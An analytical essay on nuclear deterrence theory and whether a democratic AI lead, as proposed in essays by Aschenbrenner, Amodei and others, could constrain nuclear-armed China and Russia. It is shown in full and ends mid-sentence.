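# Can a Democratic Lead in AI Constrain Nuclear-Armed China and Russia?

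## Nuclear deterrence and the secure second strike

Leaders and former staff of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued in several essays that democracies should lead in the technology so that they can deter, contain or outmatch autocracies, mainly China and Russia. Both countries can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which has long limited what a stronger rival can force on them.

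An AI lead means that one state or coalition has clearly more capable AI than its rivals, or clearly more of it. Such a lead could bring large economic and military advantages, for instance through faster weapons research or better intelligence analysis. Judging what it can achieve against a state that can still retaliate has to start from the theory of nuclear deterrence, which strategists worked out during the Cold War and still argue about.

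### Why survival matters more than numbers

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from doing something. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) credits the political scientist Glenn Snyder with separating two forms of it in 1960. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs whatever the attacker would gain, while deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment. The strategist Bernard Brodie saw what this meant for the American military as early as 1946. Its chief purpose had been to win wars, he said, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them," as quoted in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

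A state's ability to punish a nuclear attack depends on whether its own warheads would survive that attack. Suppose state A has 2,000 nuclear warheads and state B has 200, all at a few bases whose locations A knows. A can strike those bases without warning and leave B with nothing to retaliate with. B's warheads therefore give A little reason for restraint, and they give B a strong reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses them.

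If B puts 20 of its 200 warheads on a submarine that A cannot find, A's attack destroys the other 180, but the 20 on the submarine can still devastate 20 of A's cities. A could triple its arsenal without changing this, because extra warheads do not help it find the submarine. B could scrap half its land-based warheads and lose very little deterrence.

B has gained a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage the attacker would not accept. When two rivals both have this ability, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes this as having limited great-power conflict since the late 1950s, because each side expects near-certain and devastating retaliation if it launches a large nuclear attack.

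In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that deterrence comes from having enough weapons to destroy the other side's cities, and that "this capability is an absolute, not a relative, one." Before nuclear weapons, an army large enough to protect one country was usually large enough to threaten its neighbour, so one state's safety came at another's expense. But two states can both have a secure second strike, and neither has to respond if the other keeps building weapons.

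In 1959, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, criticized the increasingly popular view that if America could devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs, it mattered little whether the Soviets could reply with 5,000. It dismissed this view as a facile excuse for holding down defence spending.

There is no settled answer to how much damage is "unacceptable", because it depends on what the attacking government values and hopes to win. American officials sometimes tried to measure it by comparing how the two sides would fare. A 1972 White House memorandum asked for forces that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union after a nuclear war. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), called this approach "remarkably apolitical". He thought it more useful to ask whether the better-off survivor would still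 regret having fought. The threshold may be low. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said privately that the missiles in Cuba alone, which he believed numbered about two dozen, would have been a substantial deterrent to him.

Governments have made their nuclear forces survivable in different ways. The United States keeps weapons in hardened silos, on bombers and on ballistic-missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by being hard to find. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire a nuclear missile and survive by moving and hiding. Some redundancy is deliberate, because a method that exposes one kind of weapon may not work against another.

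### Three ways to undo a second strike

An attack on an enemy's weapons and military forces is a counterforce attack, as opposed to an attack on cities, which strategists call countervalue. The most ambitious kind of counterforce attack is a disarming strike, also called a splendid first strike: an opening blow that destroys so much of the rival's nuclear force that it cannot retaliate effectively. It is only one of the ways in which a second strike might fail. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out three in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that runs a podcast:

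- The attacker can destroy the weapons, which requires locating all of them, including submarines and mobile launchers.
- It can stop the launch order, by disabling nuclear command and control: the people, sensors and communications through which a state decides on a launch and orders it.
- It can intercept the missiles, with defences good enough that the threat of retaliation loses its credibility.

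A rough formula shows how these fit together. Let N be the number of warheads the victim owns, s the share that survives the attack, c the share of survivors whose crews receive and carry out a launch order, and p the share of launched warheads that gets past the defences. The number that arrives is then

R = N × s × c × p.

With 200 warheads, 10 per cent survival, 80 per cent of orders carried out and half the missiles intercepted, R is 8. None of these measures is close to perfect, but together they cut the retaliation from 200 warheads to 8. That would be extraordinary damage limitation (reducing the harm of an enemy's retaliation without necessarily preventing it), but it would still leave eight cities in ruins.

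The formula understates the attacker's risk because it gives only an expected number of survivors, while a leader deciding on a first strike must also consider the bad outcomes. If B's survivors are all aboard one submarine, the attacker either finds it or does not, and the average describes neither result. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation. Jervis noted that an attacker in the 1970s would have had to rely on weapons never tested under full operational conditions, accuracy figures from test ranges, and guesses about the strength of enemy silos and the environmental effects of huge nuclear explosions. Better AI might reduce some of these doubts, but it would have to reduce them enough for a head of government to risk losing cities if the strike failed.

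A state that fears losing its weapons to a first strike can also adopt a policy of launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. To destroy the state's missiles in their silos, an attacker would then also have to blind the sensors or delay the launch order. But leaders would have only minutes to judge whether a warning was real, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

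### Resolve against strength

If all-out war would ruin both sides, a threat to start one is hard to believe, and it is not obvious why either side should ever give way. The economist Thomas Schelling answered that nuclear powers compete in taking risks. A government can put pressure on its rival without promising to destroy them both. It can send troops, put forces on alert or fire a single weapon, and each step raises the chance that events will run out of control. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The side that can bear less of the shared risk backs down first.

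Suppose a state gains v if it prevails in a dispute, loses L if the dispute ends in nuclear war, and gets nothing if it backs down. If the probability of war is p, standing firm has an expected value of (1 − p)v − pL, which is positive only when p is below v/(v + L). Suppose L is 100 for both states. State A values the issue at 1, so it will tolerate a risk of war of about 1 per cent. State B, whose own territory is at stake, values the issue at 5 and will tolerate nearly 5 per cent. B will therefore outlast A, whatever the relative size of their arsenals, as long as each can do the other the same ruinous damage.

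Schelling and Jervis made standard the view that disputes between nuclear powers depend more on resolve and risk than on relative strength. Jervis wrote that the "balance of resolve" matters more than the balance of military power. He argued that even escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at every level of fighting short of all-out war, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to get its way, because the stronger side still risks the fighting spreading to its cities. Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours a current example. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, but there are firm limits to American leverage on matters Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always act in ways that raise the risk of nuclear war.

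The defender in a dispute tends to have more resolve. Jervis argued that the state protecting the status quo usually values the territory or issue more than its challenger does. Schelling reached a similar conclusion by examining how threats work. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he coined the word compellence for using threats to make a rival act, as opposed to deterring it from acting. In his example, a driver who parks across a road has only to wait, and an oncoming driver must decide whether to crash. A driver who wants the parked car to move has the harder job, because he must build up so much speed that he can no longer stop, yet leave the other driver just enough time to get out of the way.

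Compellence requires a state to move first and set a deadline. The state must also convince its rival that the pressure will end once the rival complies, since a government that expects a second demand has less reason to grant the first. Schelling noted that making an opponent stop something it is already doing is much like compellence. An AI lead that helped deter Russia from attacking a NATO member might be of little use in compelling it to leave land it already occupies.

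None of this makes nuclear powers safe from pressure, or from each other. Glenn Snyder described a "stability-instability paradox", in which two sides that are confident nobody will start an all-out nuclear war may each feel freer to provoke or fight at lower levels. In the 1970s advocates of "flexible response", including the American defence secretaries James Schlesinger and Harold Brown, concluded that the United States needed a wide range of limited nuclear options. Jervis replied that even a very small chance of escalation is enough to deter serious encroachments, though he conceded that leaders miscalculate. Japan, for example, attacked the United States in 1941 knowing that it could not win an all-out war. The defender's advantage is also less clear when a great power is protecting an ally. Preble and Ruiz point out that few people doubt a state would retaliate for an attack on itself,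 but an American promise to risk Honolulu for Taipei is much harder to believe.

A minority of scholars hold that superiority still matters. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig accepts that crises are contests in risk-taking but argues that a larger arsenal changes how much risk a state will take. In the arithmetic above, the superior state has a lower L because it expects to suffer less in a war. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) tested this on 52 pairs of nuclear-armed states facing each other in a crisis and found that the superior state was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, found that superior states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

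That is a very large effect to draw from 52 observations, and it has not held up well. *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins et al.) reanalysed the data and found that the result depends heavily on the statistical model and on how the researcher codes each case. Other studies have variously found that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on crisis outcomes. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) argues that such disagreement is unsurprising, because different crises follow different logics and the findings change with the cases a researcher selects.

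Kroenig's mechanism is logically sound, but it matters in practice only if superiority prevents nearly all of the damage. In the example, A would have to cut its expected losses from 100 to 20 before its tolerance for risk matched B's. Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in a 2019 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that losses do not fall so easily, because once tens of warheads have hit major cities, fire, fallout and social collapse make further differences in the size of the attack almost meaningless.

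Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two other political scientists, make a different point that matters more for AI. They argued in 2006 that the United States had reached, or would soon reach, nuclear primacy over its rivals, and in a 2020 book that competing for nuclear advantage is rational. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* groups them with Austin Long and Brendan Green, who hold that states have never stopped trying to make their rivals' nuclear forces less survivable. On this view, a state has to keep working to maintain a secure second strike because its rivals are trying to take it away.

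This contradicts Jervis less than it seems to. He wrote that nothing short of "a first-strike capability" could remove the fear of devastation, so his theory already included the condition under which it would no longer apply. He doubted that statesmen would ever trust such a capability enough to use it. Winter-Levy, speaking to 80,000 Hours, applied the same condition to AI. He expects that even a very large AI advantage would not let one nuclear power dominate another while retaliation remains possible. If AI made retaliation impossible, its owner could threaten and coerce without a rival.

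## What the essays say about nuclear weapons

People from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have written essays calling for a democratic military lead. The essays differ sharply over nuclear retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asserts that a large enough AI lead would defeat it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that an autocracy's AI might defeat nuclear retaliation, but he has twice described what a democratic lead could achieve and not mentioned that China and Russia could retaliate.

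A paper by OpenAI staff does not argue for superiority and leaves the question open. Shorter statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir do not address it.

### Aschenbrenner's claim that AI would defeat retaliation

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the arrival of very capable AI, in June 2024. He argues that whoever leads on superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, will have a decisive military advantage. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would work day and night on new weapons, and he expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce the weapons in enormous quantities.

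Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, which he uses to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. An American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison cannot show what such a lead would do against a state that has them.

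He takes up that case in a short subsection, under a heading which declares that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks it likely that superintelligence would let its owner destroy a rival's deterrent in a preemptive attack, and he names several ways to do it:

- Better sensor networks and analysis could locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines now in service.
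- Millions or billions of stealthy drones the size of mice could slip behind enemy lines, find the nuclear forces, sabotage them and "decapitate" them, which in military usage means killing or cutting off the commanders.
- Better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.
- Entirely new science might offer something else. His example is a way of deactivating all the weapons remotely.

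In the earlier formula for retaliation, R = N × s × c × p, an attacker can influence only s, c and p once the victim has built its N warheads, and these routes lower all three. Finding and sabotaging weapons lowers s, the share that survives. Decapitation lowers c, the share whose crews receive and carry out a launch order, and missile defence lowers p, the share that gets through. Aschenbrenner does not present the routes as a combination, but they would work together.

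He supports only one of these routes with a real case. In April 2024 Iran launched some 300 missiles at Israel, by his count, and the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of them. None carried a nuclear warhead, so Israel could tolerate the few that got through. He gives each of the other routes a sentence or less, and doesn't estimate their cost or explain how an attacker would know it had found every submarine.

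Aschenbrenner's wording becomes more confident over the subsection, moving from "it seems likely" to "no contest". He writes that a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that the side with that lead could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". He suggests that months might be enough if AI improves very rapidly, because the leading side's systems could go from roughly human ability to well beyond it in that time. His examples for this shorter lead are hacking that shuts down a rival's forces, drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader and official, and new biological weapons. He does not explain how any of these would stop a submarine already at sea from firing. Just before the subsection, he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow things down.

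Aschenbrenner's most basic purpose in wanting the lead is to keep the Chinese Communist Party from using superintelligence to conquer other countries or make its own rule permanent. He also wants time for safety. A country with a two-year lead could delay for six months to check that it can control its systems, but one with a two-month lead would feel forced to keep racing. Neither purpose requires making China do anything, though the first requires the United States to stay strong enough to resist China.

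Another, more ambitious aim of his is for the United States to use its lead "to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", as it did when it offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for joining a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. He adds that American military power ultimately backed that regime. But the exchange was mainly with states without nuclear weapons. Enforcing rules about AI on China or Russia would be compellence against states that can retaliate, which is probably why his case depends so heavily on the claim about disarming them.

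He does not assume that the United States will win. China could build power stations and data centres faster, and it could steal American algorithms or finished models, so the same capability might threaten the American deterrent. He expects a close race to repeatedly produce new weapons that destabilize deterrence. Some of the developments he imagines, such as nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's and undetectable delivery systems, would help the side trying to retaliate.

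### Amodei's fear for the democracies' own deterrent

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei approaches nuclear weapons from the defender's side, considering what a dictatorship might do with "powerful AI". He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one state's military controlled such AI and no other state had an equivalent, he writes, it would outsmart the rest at every turn, as in a war between humans and mice.

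He describes four tools that such a state could use: swarms of autonomous drones, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda, and AI that advises on strategy. Millions or billions of armed drones could form an unbeatable army. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China has an autocratic government, a high-tech surveillance state, and AI second only to America's. He also warns that democratic governments and AI companies could abuse the same tools.

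One objection is that there may be less to fear from conquest by drones, because a country facing it can always threaten a nuclear response. Amodei replies that he is "not totally sure" this threat would work against powerful AI, which might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, conduct influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, or launch a cyberattack on the satellites that detect nuclear launches.

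These attacks would do different kinds of damage. Destroying submarines would remove the most secure second-strike weapons. Influence operations would leave the weapons intact but make people less likely to fire them. Amodei does not say how these operations would work, though elsewhere in the essay he imagines AI models that have years of knowledge about a person and could persuade many people to adopt almost any attitude. Blinding the satellites would destroy no warheads, and submarines could still fire afterwards. It would matter most to a state that relied on launch on warning.

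Amodei has two further worries that do not involve disabling anything. First, an aggressor might take over a country using only surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. Second, he suggests in footnote 34 that an attacker might "call our bluff" even if the deterrent still worked. He doubts that a democracy would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering the country, because such an attack might seem worse than a conventional one but less severe than a nuclear one.

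Cold War strategists also worried that nuclear threats would fail to stop lesser attacks. The problem is probably most serious for allies, because a promise to risk nuclear war for another country is already hard to believe.

In the same footnote, Amodei also warns that two governments might reach different judgements about how well nuclear deterrence works in the age of AI. He thinks this could change the game theory of nuclear conflict in a destabilizing way. This could happen even if AI had not defeated anyone's deterrent, as long as one side believed it had.

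In footnote 33 he concludes that nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents more secure against powerful AI. He does not think they can count on this to solve the problem, because nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or which defences will work against it. Chinese and Russian planners could read the footnote as advice to make their own deterrents more secure.

This passage is much more tentative than Aschenbrenner's subsection. Amodei allows that the attacks may not be feasible and that the deterrent may remain effective, but he considers the stakes too high to take the risk. His argument does not require the attacks to be likely, because even a modest chance that China could find American submarines would justify protecting them better. However, the passage concerns an autocracy threatening a democracy's deterrent, and he does not claim here that democratic AI could disarm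 China or Russia.

### OpenAI's open question

In February 2026, OpenAI published a more technical paper, *AI and International Security*, for which Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security, including the heads of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and the research organization RAND. None of the interviewees expressed confidence in predicting how AI would change relations between states. The paper avoids forecasts of its own and recommends that AI companies help governments by reducing the technical uncertainties. It does not call for democracies to hold a military lead.

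Its main nuclear example is a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI has undersea sensing technology improving ten times faster than before. By 2040, the technology would be where it would otherwise have been in about 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles. By the paper's calculation, before the last of them first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of where it would otherwise have been when that submarine retired.

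The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, given without an estimate of how likely it is. Still, the arithmetic shows why AI could be a problem for submarines even if nobody knows how to find them now. Navies design a submarine to stay hidden for decades against detection methods that they expect to improve at a familiar pace. If those methods improve faster, a submarine could become obsolete long before anyone can build its replacement.

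Pruet and colleagues say the example is "not purely speculative". Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance a submarine causes and combine it with other kinds of signal. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, can make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors, but they must generally be kept very cold, so they are awkward to use in the field. AI has begun to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. If the search succeeded, a navy might spread large numbers of detectors across the sea. When the paper appeared, nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough.

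Some of the other advances listed in the paper could also affect retaliation. Coatings that absorb radar and infrared would make aircraft and ships harder to detect, and the resulting contest between stealth and surveillance would leave states less sure that their second-strike forces would survive. Better batteries would let unmanned vehicles operate for longer, which would put pressure on nuclear forces. A breakthrough in codebreaking could let an enemy forge messages, which could lead to misunderstanding and escalation. Some of these advances would help the side hiding its forces and others the side searching for them, and the paper does not predict which side would gain more.

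Pruet and colleagues report a similar division over whether AI will speed up science much. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Against this, they cite a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might slow science down by making better predictions from wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues think the evidence for a substantial acceleration is growing stronger by the day, but that nobody has a sound way to project it.

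The paper also considers whether AI will make secrets harder to keep. An AI system might infer protected information from facts that nobody thought to protect. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the authors that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". She was not speaking specifically of nuclear forces, but they have patterns too. For example, a mobile launcher needs fuel, guards, maintenance and roads that can bear its weight. The paper adds that a state might make important discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders could not observe them. A rival might then have no warning that someone had learned how to find its weapons.

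Pruet and colleagues then describe two nations, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can race on or agree to preserve rough parity, and the follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI with an early attack. If AI improves gradually, the follower has little reason to attack, since it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If AI might suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could be worse than war, so the follower has a much stronger reason to strike first. The paper does not determine which case is closer to the truth. It also mentions a possibility in between, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity.

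This is the most careful of the company texts on the subject, but it also takes the least definite position. According to the text, AI might expose submarines, and a government would be unwise to ignore that possibility. It does not estimate the chance of a successful disarming strike, which would require more than finding submarines.

### Plans that leave retaliation out

Amodei set out his most detailed plan for a democratic lead in October 2024, more than a year before he wrote about the nuclear deterrent. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI, proposed an "entente strategy", a name taken from a forthcoming RAND paper. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment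 for making them.

The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and pressure its adversaries with it, while offering a share in the benefits of powerful AI to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition to gain those benefits and avoid fighting "a superior foe".

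Amodei never mentions those adversaries' nuclear forces in the essay. He mentions civil nuclear power as a technology that regulation and misplaced fears have held back, and he compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. But the stick is the threat of losing a war, and he does not consider an adversary that could lose on the battlefield and still destroy the winner's cities.

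Amodei hopes the strategy might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union broke up. Moscow still had thousands of nuclear warheads in 1991, so such a world would not necessarily require anyone to disarm Russia. But Amodei also wants democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries. He suggests they could supply information and AI services that autocracies cannot block, including an AI that helps dissidents organize against a dictator. A government that saw this as a threat to its survival would have a great deal of resolve.

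The essay does offer a method for thinking about such problems. Amodei argues that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and he lists what limits that help: the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. He applies this method at length to biology, where he expects progress to be perhaps ten times faster and doubts that a century of it could fit into one year. He does not apply it to military superiority. Anyone using AI to hunt submarines would face some of the same limits, since they would have to build and place sensors and collect data in a noisy ocean.

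*The Adolescence of Technology* contains a shorter version of the plan, a few paragraphs after it discusses the nuclear deterrent. Amodei recommends denying China chips and using AI to help democracies resist autocracies, because he sees no real alternative to matching and then surpassing their military strength. If the United States and its allies gained the dominant share of powerful AI, their coalition could defend itself against autocracies and also "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses".

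In this passage, Amodei does not mention Chinese or Russian nuclear weapons or say whether the attacks he has just described would also work against an autocracy's deterrent. The coalition's power over a nuclear-armed rival may depend on whether they would. Containment could have a modest aim, such as stopping an autocracy from expanding, which the United States pursued for decades against a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Limiting how the Chinese government watches its own citizens would go further, because it would mean changing what the government does inside China.

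Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in The Washington Post in July 2024 that the world must choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reported that he wanted a US-led coalition to protect its lead with better security, build far more data centres and power plants, settle its policy on exports and foreign investment, and help set international norms. He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they could develop new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data.

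Altman does not discuss nuclear retaliation. He refers to nuclear matters only once, when he mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model for an international body on AI. He also wants to keep talking to China. Omitting retaliation matters less here than in Amodei's essays because Altman does not propose military superiority or suggest that the coalition could force anything on a nuclear-armed state.

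Karp does discuss nuclear deterrence, but he predicts its end. He runs Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and companies and is not a frontier AI developer. In April 2026, Palantir posted a 22-point summary of his book on X, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune (2026) described the post as a manifesto. Point 12 of the summary, *The Technological Republic in Brief*, states that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I. is set to begin". The point is two sentences long and does not explain why Chinese or Russian missiles would no longer be a deterrent.

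Karp had offered a reason of sorts two years earlier, in remarks to The New York Times quoted by Fortune (2024). He thought the nuclear deterrent had become less effective because the West was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons "whereas our adversaries might". His reason concerns willingness to use the weapons, not AI. If Russia and China really are readier to use them than the West, their threats to retaliate are more believable than Western ones, which would make them harder to constrain.

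### From superiority to arms talks

Amodei's position on the AI race changed during 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He thought democracies could slow down only slightly, by using export controls to hold the autocracies back for a few years and spending part of that time on safety. By June he was pressing for binding regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared how AI would reshape policy to how nuclear weapons had reshaped geopolitics.

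In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He still held that declining to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) reported that he had compared the AI race with China to the nuclear tensions of the Cold War and urged talks in the style of arms limitation. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had dismissed a treaty on AI safety as fanciful, arguing that either side could too easily break out of it and race to superintelligence.

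The comparison with arms limitation counts against the entente strategy, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their missiles while each could still destroy the other, and neither had to defeat the other's retaliation first. Amodei still favors a democratic lead, however, and claimed in the September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. The commentator Bauschard (2026) disputed this claim in *The Race to What?*. He agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asked how a marginal advantage in AI models turns into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

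## The missing step in the argument

Breaking the case for a democratic lead into premises makes it easier to test. None of the essays sets it out this way, but Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies comes closest:

1. Democracies gain an AI lead over China and Russia.
2. The lead makes the democracies militarily superior.
3. Military superiority lets them deter autocracies, contain them and limit what they do with AI.

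Critics have mostly attacked the first premise or warned about the dangers of trying to make it true. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argued that if Western countries pursue Amodei's strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will neglect safety and lose control of what they build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect spying to make any lead short-lived.

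The argument has a gap even if the lead is large, safe and lasting, because China and Russia each have a secure second-strike capability. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that discussions of the military uses of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) generally leave out nuclear deterrence. Even Tegmark, who quotes Amodei's strategy at length to attack it, does not mention Chinese or Russian retaliation.

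In the second premise, military superiority means the ability to win battles. According to the third premise, this ability gives a state control over what its rival does. That follows only if a state that can win battles can also get its way while the loser can still destroy the winner's cities.

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that military superiority usually can't force a nuclear-armed power to back down. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, an intense conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could win even if its opponent cared more about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more of the risk of nuclear war that Schelling described. A side that has lost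 on the battlefield can keep bidding.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this has not noticeably helped it make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over the North. This gap is relevant to AI because much of AI's expected military benefit would come through faster economic growth. North Korea is an imperfect test because Seoul is so close to the border that a conventional bombardment would also be terrible. But China and Russia have far larger arsenals, so they should be harder to coerce.

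This weakens some of the essays' conclusions more than others. Democracies with nuclear weapons can still deter an invasion or a nuclear attack on themselves, but they can already do that without an AI lead. They may be able to stop an autocracy from expanding in places that matter as much to them as to their rival. It no longer follows that they can limit how Beijing uses AI on its own citizens, or make their adversaries give up competing, because a government will run great risks to protect its own rule. Amodei's strategy also offers adversaries a share in the benefits of AI. Nuclear weapons don't make that offer less attractive, but a government that can retaliate is freer to refuse it.

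*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI, illustrates how much depends on the missing step. For an ordinary nuclear standoff, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize V* that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I is the loss the attacker bears whether or not the strike works. If D is 100, I is 1 and the strike has an even chance of working, the prize must be worth at least 102, more than the damage from a nuclear war. With a 99 per cent chance, a prize of about 2 is enough.

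The model's AI race has no such term for retaliation. In the model, whoever first builds AGI and keeps control of it dominates the other side in every domain, so there is "no credible threat of a second strike". This is an assumption, and advocates of a democratic lead would have to show that it is true of China and Russia.

### Three repairs

The most direct way to repair the argument is to claim that AI will remove a nuclear rival's ability to launch a second strike. Aschenbrenner claims this openly, as does Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, who argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. Pimpale says a state would have a "decisive strategic advantage" if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. By that definition, a coalition that could disarm China but not Russia would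 not have this advantage. Fearon says a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defence would cancel the main effects of nuclear weapons, but he considers neither likely.

Adding this claim would restore the whole conclusion, provided a government was willing to act on its advantage. Karp has announced that the atomic age of deterrence is ending, but he doesn't explain how AI would end it, so his announcement doesn't supply the missing claim. Amodei's 2024 strategy never makes the claim either, but seems to depend on it wherever it relies on adversaries' fear of fighting a superior foe.

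Another way to save the argument is to limit its goal to defending third parties, such as Taiwan, without trying to change how China or Russia is governed. Parts of *The Adolescence of Technology* fit this goal well. Amodei gives high priority to defending democracies already under attack, and names Ukraine and, because of cyberattacks, Taiwan. The defenders could succeed by making an invasion fail (deterrence by denial), without having to destroy anyone's nuclear forces. But a coalition with this aim would have to give up on limiting repression inside China.

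The aim could also be purely preventive, to stop an autocracy from gaining the lead. Amodei argues for this on the grounds that each generation of AI can help design and train the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead. He wants to keep an authoritarian country from reaching this self-improvement loop first. He writes that China is several years behind the United States in producing the most advanced chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. Refusing to sell chips to China does not require China's compliance, so nuclear weapons are much less of an obstacle to it. Altman's call for a US-led coalition fits this preventive aim, and so does Aschenbrenner's most basic purpose, which is to keep the Chinese Communist Party from using superintelligence for conquest.

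Most of *The Adolescence of Technology* therefore does not depend on any claim about disarming China. The exception is Amodei's hope that a coalition with the dominant share of powerful AI could limit how autocracies abuse the technology. He wants this because, even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still use it to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. That is a serious worry, but defending Taiwan or staying ahead of China would do little to address it.

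OpenAI's paper needs no repair, because Pruet and colleagues do not argue for superiority in the first place.

### A dilemma about deterrence

Stopping an autocracy from taking the lead looks like the safest of these positions, but its urgency depends on what a Chinese lead could do to democracies that have their own nuclear weapons. That in turn depends on whether AI can defeat retaliation. Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that AGI is a grave danger whoever wins if it undermines deterrence.

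Applied to the case for a democratic lead, this becomes an argument from symmetry:

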